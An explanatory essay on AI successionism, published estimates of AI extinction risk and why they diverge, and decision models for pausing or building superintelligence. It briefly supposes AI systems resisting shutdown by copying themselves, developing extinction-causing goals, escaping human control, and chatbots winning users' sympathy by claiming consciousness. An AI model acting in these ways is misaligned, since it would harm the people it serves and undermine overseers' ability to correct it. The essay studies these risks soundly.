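Kulveit offers a psychological explanation in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He argues that ideas can spread because they relieve an uncomfortable tension, whether or not they are true. Someone who builds advanced AI may know that it could end humanity, but still want to think of himself as a good person. If he comes to believe that replacing humanity with AI is progress, he can see himself as a hero instead of a danger. The same belief can comfort people who dread becoming obsolete or want to be on the winning side of history.

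Kulveit thinks supporters of succession build their view from familiar ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, opposition to prejudice and faith in progress. Chatbots could help spread this view, because a chatbot that claims to be conscious may win its users' sympathy and protection.

The explanation is plausible, but Kulveit doesn't test it, and it isn't evidence for or against the views themselves. Fear of death could just as easily explain why people believe that humanity must survive. One of Kulveit's separate arguments against replacement is that most people want their children to inherit the future, so anyone who tried it would need force or trickery. That is a strong objection to replacing people now, but a weaker one to a handover that later generations might freely choose.

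### What do the public and AI researchers think?

Recent polls have asked about AI having power over people more often than about AI replacing them. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports that 69 per cent of American adults were at least somewhat concerned about this in summer 2025. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent had used a major AI tool, but that Americans preferred people to make important decisions.

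*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) measured support for protecting the welfare of different groups. Among the American public, 91 per cent supported it for animals, 43 per cent for AI with subjective experience and 22 per cent for AI without. Only 12 per cent of AI researchers supported it for AI without subjective experience. Whether AIs feel anything matters to many people, but someone can support protecting AIs without wanting them to take humanity's place.

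Support for giving AI control seems much higher among people who work on AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) found that many people in San Francisco considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover. The estimate is one writer's impression, and it concerns control, not extinction. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has denied that he or the company supports a handover, but Williams thinks Amodei's writing suggests otherwise.

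Most public arguments about AI and extinction are about what will happen, not whether extinction would be bad. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and found that guests disagreed about existential risk mainly because their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect differed. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks people can manage the danger and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks they can't, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

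## How reliable are the estimates of extinction risk?

People who consider extinction unacceptable still disagree about how likely it is. Estimates of the danger from AI range from less than 0.5 per cent to around 50 per cent, partly because people were answering different questions.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 specialists in various global dangers and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting short-term events. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while the median AI specialist put it at 3 per cent.

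*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean was 16 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Salib and Goldstein cite this survey, and Katja Grace, who led it, also wrote the counterarguments to MIRI's kind of case.

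The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts, which it surveys every month. In May and June 2026, it asked them about the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progresses so rapidly that it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

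Some of the best-known estimates are each one person's judgement. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’*, he rated the risk from existing models as low but was worried about future systems that could improve themselves. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the Nobel prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction, and that Amodei has estimated a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which may not mean extinction.

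| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% |
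| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard talk, beforehand | 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies face little interference | No limit | 40–60% |
| Evan Hubinger | 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |

All except Hubinger's figure are medians.

### Why the figures don't line up

An estimate can be several times higher or lower depending on which outcome forecasters are asked about. The tournament's AI specialists gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 but a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity. Grace says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it is unclear how much of the researchers' 5 per cent refers to literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low.

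People also repeat estimates without saying whose they are. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI as near 3 per cent, but that was the specialists' figure. The superforecasters' estimate was about an eighth of that.

The period matters just as much. If the risk is the same every year, the formula for adding up yearly risks also works backwards. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years means a risk of

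1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year

The specialists' 3 per cent covers about 78 years, which works out at 0.04 per cent a year. Hubinger's figure is a little over three times theirs but covers a much shorter period, so his yearly risk is about 27 times as high.

Converting an estimate to an annual risk helps in comparing averages, but it doesn't reliably predict the risk beyond the period the estimate covers. A risk of 1.05 per cent a year would add up to about 54 per cent by 2100 if it stayed constant. Hubinger was talking about only one decade, though, and the risk could be far lower afterwards if most of the danger comes when superintelligence first arrives.

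Some estimates also assume that advanced AI arrives, while others include the chance that it never does. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median estimate rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent when they assumed AGI by 2070, and the specialists' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The starting figures differ from the tournament's because fewer people answered the follow-up. The follow-up question wasn't limited to extinction caused by AI, so a little of the rise may come from other dangers.

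The most comparable estimates from 2022 and 2026 are of the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The tournament's specialists put it at 12 per cent, and the later panel put it between 2 and 10 per cent, depending on the speed of progress. The later panel includes many kinds of expert, and the two groups answered under different assumptions, so the lower figures don't establish that experts have become less worried.

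### How wording changes the answer

Grace and her colleagues randomly assigned each researcher one of three versions of their question. The first was about extinction or severe disempowerment from "future AI advances", and the median answer was 5 per cent. The second was about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The third version added a 100-year limit to the first, and the median was again 5 per cent.

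The researchers' dates were also inconsistent. They estimated a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they didn't expect a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation until 2116.

The most extreme example comes from a related study of college graduates by the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues. Some first saw the odds of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their own estimates as "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that this undermines the AI researchers' answers, because someone who meant one in a million would be more likely to write 0 or 1 per cent than 5, and because researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher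 figures than those who hadn't.

Even careful forecasters can misreport what a survey question measured. The institute's panel estimated what share of its members would later say that AI had progressed rapidly by 2030. The average estimate was 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected its report after a reader objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

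### Who chose to answer?

Only 15 per cent of the researchers whom Grace and her colleagues contacted took part in the survey. If those who feared AI were more likely to respond, the result would be too high. But the invitation didn't mention risk, most participants were paid, and about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of superhuman AI also gave a median of 5 per cent. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a few researchers who were already very worried about AI.

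The Harvard figures come from Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which surveyed people who had come to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the talk. The median estimate rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band in about an hour, although the moderator had put counterarguments to Soares. Of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

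An audience like this doesn't represent the public, let alone experts. But the result is a warning that newcomers' estimates can change easily, since one persuasive speaker changed so many of them.

People who work on AI safety hold their views more firmly, but many of them chose the work because they already thought the danger was serious. They also know the systems better than most outsiders, so it would also be a mistake to discount everything they say. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Used that way, the number is not comparable to the failure rate of an aircraft engine, which engineers can measure.

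### Does a good record help?

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The clearest failure reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* was underestimating the speed of AI progress. Superforecasters had given the outcomes of four AI questions an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and specialists had given them 24.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and specialists 8.6 per cent.

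AI researchers were too slow as well. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

The results on the other questions weaken the case that the more worried group is also right about extinction. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in green technology too, but their forecasts there were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

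The institute also found no meaningful correlation between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their estimates of long-term risk.

A more basic problem is that forecasters improve by learning when they were wrong, but nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it. For questions beyond 2030, the tournament therefore rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. The people who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk, with medians of 0.088 per cent among superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among AI specialists, though only five specialists were in that top group. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored higher by predicting one another, which may only mean that they are a small group who talk to each other a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes extending track records to distant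 questions as an open problem.

The superforecasters raised their estimate to 1 per cent when they assumed AGI by 2070. An earlier date might raise it further, because there would be more time for things to go wrong. But even if their only mistake was to expect AI too late, correcting it would leave most of the gap between them and people like Hubinger, because the two sides also disagree about what AGI would do.

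### What changed when the two sides talked?

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried participants. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

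The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that sceptics and people worried about AI converged little in their estimates. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said that something other than the arguments they had heard led them to change their estimates. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

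Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. They differed on four other things:

- how long it would take AI to go far beyond humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction
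- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger.

The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The two groups nearly agreed when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included large falls in population or wellbeing. The worried group put the chance of at least one such outcome at 40 per cent, and the sceptics at 30 per cent.

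These beliefs came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Koçak and colleagues found a small difference of the same kind in their podcast interviews, where pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47.

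An argument with many premises can be weak even if each premise is likely. If an argument for extinction needs five premises, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only 33 per cent. But the worried group thought that survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. If survival depends on five safeguards all working, and each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of survival is also 33 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities therefore doesn't settle which side has the burden of proof.

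The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points. The sceptics said they would take real demonstrations more seriously than theory, so incidents such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might lead some of them to revise their estimates. Both groups would also learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, which suggests that these estimates aren't as independent as they look.

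Superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament disagreed about the size of the risk from AI but agreed that it deserves more work. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Are the estimates for a world without AI any better?

Estimates of natural extinction risk are fairly reliable because the fossil record limits how high that risk can be. The superforecasters put it at 0.0043 per cent by 2100, a little under half of Ord's figure. No such record exists for engineered diseases, and Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is more than 300 times the superforecasters' 1 in 10,000. Ord also counted the permanent collapse of civilisation, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

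Close agreement between estimates can also be misleading. The superforecasters and Ord both put the risk from nuclear war at around 0.1 per cent, though large nuclear powers have never fought one. Their estimates depend on disputed models of smoke and famine, and on guesses about whether leaders would start such a war.

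## How should the possible paths be compared?

People don't always need a precise estimate of the risk to choose between paths. If waiting would be better whether the chance of extinction was 5 or 50 per cent, they can wait without settling which figure is right. The following steps help to show when that is the case:

1. List options that somebody can actually choose.
2. Judge every option by the same end states over the same period.
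3. Separate transition risk from background risk.
4. Say openly how much each end state is worth.
5. Include the chance that a policy fails.
6. Change each input in turn to see which ones alter the ranking.
7. Count how much people could still reverse.

### What can anyone choose?

Nobody can decide for all of humanity to wait twenty years for advanced AI. A government can stop its own companies, but it can stop a rival's companies only by agreement, threats or force. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) therefore looks for the level of catastrophic risk above which a country's best response to its rival is to pause. That level depends on the gap between the two countries' capabilities.

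*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a higher risk of catastrophe does not stop the race to build advanced AI when the catastrophe would hit every country alike. A country that expects its rival to build the AI anyway faces the danger whether or not it builds it too. The benefit of a pause therefore depends on how far it lowers the total risk, for example by persuading the rival to pause too. A comparison should treat a pause by one country and a pause by all countries as different options.

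The comparison should also include the drawbacks that an option's supporters admit. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts lost benefits and a risk of authoritarianism as drawbacks of the joint halt it proposes.

### When should people stop waiting?

Suppose people could launch a superintelligence at any time, and safety work made it less dangerous every year. Bostrom cites a minimal model of this choice that Binder published in 2021. It has three quantities:

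- h is the background risk, the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first.
- r is the transition risk, the chance that a launch today would destroy humanity.
- k is the rate at which safety work reduces r.

The model assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk, and that the only aim is to reach one.

If people wait another year, the transition risk falls by about k × r. But there is a chance h that something else kills everyone that year, and humanity would then lose its 1 − r chance of a successful launch. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

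k × r > h × (1 − r)

The two sides are equal, and people should launch, when

r = h ÷ (h + k)

The same rule comes from maximising e^(−ht) × (1 − r), which is the chance of surviving for t years and then launching successfully.

If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and safety work reduces r by 10 per cent a year, people should launch when r reaches about 1 per cent. That takes about 23 years if r starts at 10 per cent.

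Now suppose h is 2.5 per cent, which is Bostrom's figure for the chance that a living person dies in any given year. People should then launch as soon as r is below 20 per cent, and since r is already 10 per cent, they should launch at once. The AI is as dangerous as before, but h now measures one person's chance of missing the launch instead of humanity's.

| Length of wait | Chance that humanity reaches a successful launch (h = 0.1%) | Chance that a living person does (h = 2.5%) |
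|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 years | 95.4% | 75.0% |
| 23 years | 96.7% | 55.7% |
| 50 years | 95.1% | 28.6% |
| 105 years | 90.0% | 7.2% |

Misjudging the best launch date by a decade or two makes little difference to humanity, and waiting would be worse than launching immediately only if the wait lasted more than a century. Every year matters to people alive today, although a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year is too high. At a more realistic 0.8 per cent, the rule gives a wait of about three years.

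The assumption that a launch ends the background risk is generous. If a successful superintelligence only halved it, people should wait about 30 years, until r was 0.5 per cent. If it didn't reduce the background risk at all, there would be no reason to launch for the sake of humanity's survival.

If safety progress were slower, with k at 1 per cent instead of 10, people should launch after less than ten years, with r still at 9 per cent. If k were below 0.9 per cent, they should launch immediately, because waiting would achieve so little. The advice therefore depends heavily on k, which nobody has measured.

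### How productive is safety research?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning month by month. Its model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. A short pause lowers the risk if the research done during it reduces the danger from later systems by more than the danger of running the current system in the meantime.

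The numbers in Gan's example come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. The group thinks strict safety rules could cut that chance to 40 per cent. To match that estimate, Gan assumes that a month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger.

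With these figures, a one-month pause at the start removes about fifty times as much danger as it adds. By month 16, a pause no longer lowers the risk, because the current system is already dangerous to run and a pause can prevent little further danger.

A sceptic could halve all the dangers in the model and get the same result, because the benefit and the harm of a pause would shrink together. But the sceptic might still oppose the pause, since the calculation leaves out people who die while waiting for better medicine.

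Gan's model also helps explain the disagreement over whether to pause early or late. If research is equally productive throughout, the best time for a 12-month pause is the beginning, and it lowers the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn early on doesn't apply to later systems, the best time to begin is month nine, which leaves a risk of 27 per cent instead of 30. Either change alone moves the best date by about two months at most, so the case for pausing late is strongest when both apply.

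### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example only illustrate the method. Extinction scores 0, disempowerment 0.5 and flourishing coexistence 1. Suppose that building superintelligence soon gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction, 20 per cent of disempowerment and 70 per cent of flourishing. Its score is

0.10 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 1 = 0.80

The alternative is to wait ten years. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the wait. If the wait works, safety research halves the risks of a launch, to 5 per cent for extinction and 10 per cent for disempowerment. If it fails, perhaps because some developers carry on in secret and then launch in a hurry, those risks are higher than they are now.

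| Option | Extinction | Disempowerment | Flourishing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build soon | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.80 |
| Wait, and the wait works | 6% | 10% | 84% | 0.89 |
| Wait, and the wait fails | 15% | 30% | 55% | 0.70 |

Before rounding, a wait that works scores 0.891. Each percentage point of failure lowers the expected score of waiting by 0.00191, so waiting is better than building soon unless it fails more often than

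(0.891 − 0.80) ÷ (0.891 − 0.70) ≈ 48%

People comparing paths can easily leave out the chance that a pause fails. The essay *Pausing AI is positive expected value* gives superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of going well if it arrives in 2034 and a 70 per cent chance if people pause until 2100. Its formula has no separate term for a failed pause. If superintelligence had only a 40 per cent chance of going well after a failed pause, pausing would be the worse choice when the chance of failure was above two-thirds.

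### Which inputs change the ranking?

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the new break-even chance of failure.

| What changes | Waiting is better unless it fails more than |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% of the time |
| Disempowerment is worth 0 | 49% |
| Disempowerment is worth 0.9 | 46% |
| Background risk during the wait is 0.3% a year | 39% |
| Safety work achieves half as much | 29% |
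| A failed wait wastes ten years but does no other harm | 92% |
| Only people alive today count, and 8% of them die during the wait | 11% |

The value assigned to disempowerment hardly affects the decision about whether to wait. Kulveit and Davidson could disagree completely about whether a comfortable life without control was a catastrophe and still agree on that decision. They would learn more by asking what a failed pause would look like, because the answer makes the largest difference in the table.

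The last row counts anyone who dies during the wait as a total loss. If 22 per cent of people die in ten years, as in Bostrom's model, rather than 8 per cent, waiting would score worse than building soon even if it never failed.

### Where does never building fit?

Scoring the option of never building superintelligence also requires judging how good a world without it would be. If that world has value v, the option scores v times the chance that humanity survives the period. The table uses three levels of background risk.

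| Value of a world without superintelligence | 0.01% a year for a century | 0.1% a year for a century | 0.1% a year for a thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, then over a century never building superintelligence is better than building it soon only if v is above 0.88. Over a thousand years, never building it can't be the better path, however good life without superintelligence is.

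This again assumes that superintelligence would end the background risk. If it made no difference to that risk, the scores for building soon and never building would shrink in the same proportion, and never building would score higher whenever v was above 0.80, over any period. Someone who argues against a permanent ban because small risks add up must therefore also argue that superintelligence would remove those risks.

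A permanent ban can fail too. Suppose v is 0.9 and a failed ban scores 0.70, the same as a failed wait. Over a century, the ban is then worse than building soon if its chance of failure is more than about one in eight. Staying below that threshold would be hard because the ban has to work everywhere and never lapse.

### What is it worth to keep options open?

If the ten-year wait has an even chance of failing, it scores 0.796, slightly less than building soon. The score rises to 0.82 if inspectors would detect half of all failures within two years, early enough for people to end the pause and build with the original risks. Waiting then becomes the better choice. A government that doubts whether a pause would work could therefore still start one, provided it had a good way to detect failure and could end the pause.

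Reversibility doesn't always favour waiting. A hostile superintelligence might be impossible to undo, but so are the deaths of people who die during a delay. A pause that created a powerful surveillance system could also be hard to reverse.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a regulator should handle a technology that nobody can withdraw once a company has scaled it up. People can learn about its dangers by using more of it, which is risky, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. In their model, the best policy is to cap how fast companies can scale it up and adjust the cap as evidence arrives.

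A cap set at the speed the regulator would choose itself provably gives the best guarantee against a company that may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. If the company goes more slowly than the cap, it has a reason to be cautious, and in the model its caution also benefits society. The regulator never has a reason to abandon the policy later, so companies can't gain by expecting it to give in.

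The result is useful for designing rules, but the regulator has to start with an estimate of the probability that the technology is harmful. The model also leaves out rival countries that the regulator can't control.

### What if nobody trusts the probabilities?

So far the method has assumed that people can put a probability on each outcome, but under deep uncertainty they have no credible way to do so. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, recommend first listing the ways the world might be, then discarding any option that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. For example, a halt in which researchers did no safety work would probably be worse than the same halt with cheap, useful safety research.

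After that, there is no single best way to choose. The three main rules are:

- **Expected value:** assign probabilities anyway, and choose the highest average score.
- **Maximin:** choose the option with the best worst case.
- **Minimax regret:** regret is the difference between an option's score and the best score anyone could have achieved in that situation. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

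The next example, also illustrative, shows how the rules can disagree.

| Option | Building now is safe | Building now is dangerous, but safety work succeeds | Building now is dangerous, and waiting backfires | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build soon | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Wait | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Never build | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

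Someone who is 90 per cent sure that building now is safe, and gives the other two cases 5 per cent each, would maximise expected value by building soon. The same person would never build if they followed maximin, and would wait if they followed minimax regret.

Expected value uses all the evidence, however weak, and it stops people from basing the whole decision on a very unlikely danger. But it can make a guess look precise. In the example, a person who was 80 per cent sure instead of 90 would wait, and few people can tell those two levels of confidence apart.

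The rule can also break down. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, economists including Martin Weitzman have shown that deep uncertainty about catastrophes can justify strong precaution because the usual calculations fail. If the probability of disasters falls more slowly than their harm grows, the expected loss has no limit. Scoring outcomes between 0 and 1 avoids the problem, but only by assuming a limit to how bad an outcome can be. The same reasoning could apply to disasters in a world without superintelligence, so it doesn't automatically favour a ban.

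Maximin needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive to someone who thinks one outcome is unacceptable. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1951 that it was too pessimistic because it considers only the worst case. It also gives no guidance if everyone might die on every path. For example, if the table included a nuclear war that kills everyone, the worst score for all three paths would be 0.

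Minimax regret is less pessimistic, and researchers already use it for climate policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 versions of the models that link the economy and the climate. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each version, but doesn't assign probabilities to the versions. AI policy analysts could do the same with one model built from the sceptics' beliefs and another from the worried experts' beliefs, then look for a policy that neither group would greatly regret.

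One weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option the rule rejects can change which option it recommends. Suppose a fourth option scored 0.90 when waiting backfires and 0 otherwise. Its own largest regret would be 0.95, so the rule would reject it. But adding it would raise waiting's largest regret to 0.70, and the rule would now recommend never building.

Dominitz and Manski's advice on listing the possibilities may matter more than the choice of rule. They warn against "incredible certitude", which means ruling out possibilities without good evidence, and against treating everything as equally open when some evidence is good. Under any of these rules, a person will reject building AI if they leave out every case in which it is safe, and accept it if they leave out every dangerous case. Even a careful list can't include dangers that nobody has thought of.

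The most common approach to deep uncertainty is to change the assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds, according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025). For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that spending more on AI safety is worthwhile under a wide range of assumptions, even if the risk is low. This approach can help decide how much to spend on research, but it can't settle how long a pause should last, because the answer varies too much with the assumptions.

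### Should anyone gamble with everything?

Some people would reject any risk of human extinction above a fixed limit, whatever the benefits. A limit is easy to understand, and it protects people from leaders who have persuaded themselves that the odds are good. It also gives some weight to consent, which Häggström wants from most of the world's population.

A limit on extinction risk is difficult to set because every path carries some risk. A background risk of 0.1 per cent a year would exceed a total limit of 1 per cent in just over ten years, even without AI. A monthly limit can allow far more danger than it seems to. The AI Futures Project suggests a cap of 1 per cent a month for each company, but if three companies each ran that risk for a year, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 30 per cent.

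A limit on risk can also conflict with a limit on delay. Gan considers a government that promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling without delaying AI by more than a year. In this example, safety research has to make the final system 57 times less dangerous, which takes at least 17 of the 30 available months even if all computing power is devoted to it. If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both limits. A government that promises both should therefore say in advance which one it would break.

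A less absolute rule gives bad outcomes extra weight. One version starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each improvement by the square of the chance of getting at least that far. Building soon has a 90 per cent chance of at least 0.5 and a 70 per cent chance of 1, so its score falls from 0.80 to

0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.65

For a world without superintelligence worth 0.8, the score over a century falls from 0.72 to about 0.655, so never building moves narrowly ahead. The choice between building soon and waiting hardly changes. Waiting is now better unless it fails more than about 47 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent before. Building soon and waiting are both gambles, so caution alone isn't a reason to wait.

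This kind of caution can lead to the disturbing conclusion that extinction is better than survival. Suppose that if humanity survives, it has a 70 per cent chance of a wonderful future worth 100 and a 30 per cent chance of a miserable one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40, but the cautious rule gives −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, which is worse than extinction. Pettigrew (2022) argues in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that caution could lead people who care most about the far future to favour an earlier end for humanity.

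*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that even a cautious person could try to make the miserable future less likely instead.

Another question is whose caution should count. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks people who choose on behalf of others should be cautious by default. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* objects that nobody knows how to combine people's attitudes to risk when the choice also affects who will exist, as decisions about extinction always do. Caution by default is easier to defend for people alive today, since governments can at least ask them how much risk they would accept.

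### Who loses, and whose values count?

Two options can have the same score but harm different people, because a long wait is worst for the old and the sick, while a failed launch is worst for the young.

One way to account for fairness is to score each option for each group and choose the option that is best for whichever group does worst. This would stop a healthy majority from ignoring the sick. But it could let a small group decide for everyone, even if its members gained only slightly and billions of others lost a great deal. A better compromise might be to combine a delay with much more spending on ordinary medical research, so that the people who lose most by waiting get something in return.

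Moral disagreement is harder to deal with because people may not agree on what to measure. In the first example from Binder's model, the impersonal view favours waiting 23 years, while the person-affecting view, with a death rate of 0.8 per cent, favours waiting about three. If humanity's chance of reaching a successful launch and a living person's chance of reaching it are given equal weight, the resulting wait is between eight and nine years.

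This gives both views some influence, but supporters of either could reject the weights. Someone who counts trillions of future people would say humanity's chance of survival matters far more than one living person's. If the two sides added up all the lives they care about, those future people would outweigh everyone alive today, even if the impersonal view had only a small chance of being right. If each view got a fixed share of the influence instead, neither could completely outweigh the other, but people would still have to agree on the shares.
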